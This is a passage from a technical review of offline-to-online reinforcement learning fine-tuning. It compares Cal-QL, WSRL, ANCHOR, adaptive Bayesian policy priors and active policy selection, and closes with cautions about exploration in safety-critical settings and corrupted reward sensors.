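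Suppose the behaviour policy in the earlier example is worth 5. The good action's score would stay near 5 instead of falling to 1, and the action worth 3 would not overtake it. An action worth 6 could still overtake it, so calibration limits how bad the misleading actions can be but does not remove them.

| Average over 11 tasks | Before | After | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
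| CQL, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Calibration matters most with narrow data. Nakamoto and colleagues built an AntMaze dataset from a scripted controller that always walked the ant from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values on this dataset were far too low, and its performance dropped when fine-tuning began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. The two methods performed alike on the more varied antmaze-medium-diverse data, which fits the small difference between them in CORL's AntMaze results.

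The Adroit results are harder to reconcile. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL scored between 92 and 99 on three hand tasks, but it stayed near zero in CORL, Tarasov and colleagues' implementation. The two groups used different versions of the data, and Tarasov and colleagues say their implementation needs more tuning.

### Dropping the old log

All the fine-tuning runs in the tables above that started from an offline policy kept training on the old log. This slows learning as datasets grow, and the log may no longer be available. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned without the log. On a Kitchen task, IQL and CQL fell to almost 0% success and did not recover. Cal-QL recovered but struggled to improve on its starting level.

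They describe the cause as a downward spiral.

1. The first online transitions lead to next states and actions that the log does not contain.
2. Pessimistic pretraining gave these pairs low scores, so the targets r + γQ(s′,a′) are too low.
3. Training spreads the low values to the actions the agent has just taken. With no old data in the batches, the critic also stops fitting the logged actions.
4. If CQL's penalty is still active, it pushes the scores of untried actions lower still.
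5. By the time real rewards correct the critic, the actor has lost its pretrained behaviour.

This explanation fits CQL better than IQL, because IQL never lowers the scores of unseen actions. IQL's values fell too, but its policy also has another problem: without the old log, it imitates only its own recent actions. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of feedback loop in three methods with flow-based policies, one of them a relative of IQL. Continued cloning quickly erased the pretrained behaviour and reduced the variety of actions, so the critic had little useful exploration to learn from. Freezing the cloned model at the start of fine-tuning substantially improved all three methods on seven groups of OGBench tasks.

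Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), runs the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps before any training, then fine-tunes it on this fresh data and the data collected afterwards. The online algorithm is ordinary SAC with ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step. WSRL's performance still dipped at first, but it recovered quickly and beat the other methods in most of the seven tasks. It also learned as fast as or faster than methods that kept the whole log. Leaving out the warm-up made results worse or much more variable, and replacing the fresh transitions with 5,000 from the old log also worked less well. Learning was much slower when fine-tuning continued with Cal-QL instead of SAC.

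On a real robot arm that inserts a block with pegs into matching holes, WSRL raised successes from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A strong method that learned from scratch with the same logged data in its replay buffer had no successes in 20 attempts after 50 minutes.

It is less clear whether the pretrained critic is worth keeping. Starting from it made WSRL faster in AntMaze but did not help in some other domains. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared learned values with the exact values of the online policy and found that a reused critic stayed considerably biased, while a new one was more accurate throughout.

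### Anchoring the actor

Neither repair has proved reliable in newer tests. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that Cal-QL can still lose its pretraining and that WSRL depends on the quality of the offline data. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned without the offline data and varied the length of the warm-up, the number of updates per step and the strength of Cal-QL's penalty. None of these changes consistently prevented an early collapse. They then penalised the critic for moving away from its pretrained values. The critic changed more slowly, but the policy still collapsed.

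Their method, ANCHOR, therefore restrains the actor. It maximises the average of

Q(s,a) − λ KL(π ‖ π_off)

where π_off is the pretrained policy and λ falls linearly to zero during fine-tuning. For a fixed λ, the ideal solution is π_off(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)/Z(s). This is the formula behind advantage-weighted regression, with the pretrained policy in place of the behaviour policy. ANCHOR follows the critic's gradient rather than copying recorded actions, so it can move faster than IQL once λ is small. It also keeps a weak version of CQL's penalty.

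Across six AntMaze, Kitchen and Adroit tasks, ANCHOR had the best average final success rate and much smaller early drops. A constant λ also reduced the early drops but could limit the final result. Removing the anchor from the start caused large collapses. Adding an anchor to IQL reduced its early drop but didn't improve its final performance.

Cho and colleagues' analysis shows that anchoring to a weaker pretrained policy gives up more successes. Staying close to a policy that succeeds 20 percentage points less often than the best one loses about 200 successes over 1,000 episodes, compared with about 20 if the gap is 2 points. The anchor is therefore most useful for a policy that is already good. In the hardest maze tested, ANCHOR did not improve on the pretrained policy.

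### Offline policies as priors to adapt

Calibration, warm-ups and anchors are all meant to repair the transition after conservative training has finished. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that if the policy will go on learning, the offline stage itself should be designed to produce an "adaptive policy prior". Such a policy uses what has happened since deployment, keeps some probability on uncertain but promising actions, and changes its behaviour when they fail.

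Suppose a logged action always pays 5, while an unseen action has a 0.3 probability of paying 10 every time and otherwise always pays nothing. A policy that never learns should take the logged action, since the unseen one is worth only 3 on average. Over ten rounds it earns 50. An agent with a memory can try the unseen action once and keep it only if it pays, which earns 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45 = 61.5 on average. Trying the unseen action is worthwhile with as few as three rounds.

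A policy trained by IQL or SAC-N may give unseen actions so little probability that it hardly ever tries them during fine-tuning. Ni and colleagues suggest a Bayesian alternative, in which the policy is trained to maximise its average return over many environments consistent with the logged data. The best policy under that objective experiments when the expected gain in return from the information exceeds the expected loss from experimenting.

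In this position paper, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier tests of adaptability used bandit-like problems or small modifications of existing tasks. They also concede that overestimation returns once explicit conservatism is relaxed, and point to planning over long horizons as a possible answer. The Bayesian calculation is usually intractable, so practical versions measure uncertainty by how much the members of an ensemble disagree. If the members agreed on a wrong estimate, this measure would miss the actions worth testing as well as the ones worth avoiding.

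### Spending a limited online budget

Exploration also requires choosing which policy collects the new data. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, start with several pretrained policies and a fixed budget of online interaction. After each round of fine-tuning, their method fits a straight line to the policy's recent results to forecast its performance, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. It switches to another policy when that policy has a higher total.

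The choice matters because fine-tuning is erratic. On a simulated swimming robot, the same algorithm with the same settings improved, stalled or got worse depending on the random seed. The best choice also depends on how many rounds remain. Suppose one candidate yields a policy worth 1 in 90% of rounds and nothing otherwise, while another yields a policy worth 3 in 10% of rounds, one worth 2 in another 10%, and nothing in the rest. With three rounds left, the best plan is to try the erratic candidate first and, if that fails, switch to the steady one.

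Bozkurt and colleagues report consistent gains over committing to one policy or dividing the budget equally. However, their objective measures only the best policy found by the end. A robot could fall in all the other rounds without affecting the result, so the method suits a simulator or a padded test area better than a hospital ward.

### Where caution should remain

The case for experimenting depends on a failed trial doing little harm. If the unseen action in the example loses 100 when it fails, trying it once and reverting to the logged action after a failure earns an expected total of −8.5 over ten rounds, compared with 50 for never trying it. Experimenting would need more than 49 rounds to come out ahead. If a failure ends the process, it never does, because no rounds remain to use the lesson.

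Cho and colleagues make a similar point about healthcare and robotics, where an early collapse can mean harmful decisions rather than a temporary dip in a learning curve. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may remain necessary, and their argument applies only to policies that will go on learning. A sepsis policy that cannot try treatments on patients gains nothing from being ready to explore. If it is allowed to learn a little, permanently anchoring it to the pretrained policy could be worth the loss in final performance, provided the pretrained policy is safe.

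Fine-tuning also corrects only errors that show up in the new returns. If the faulty sensor that corrupted the log also measures the reward after deployment, every new trial repeats the error. The agent then moves with growing confidence towards the behaviour that the sensor overrates, and lifting the offline restraint speeds up this shift.
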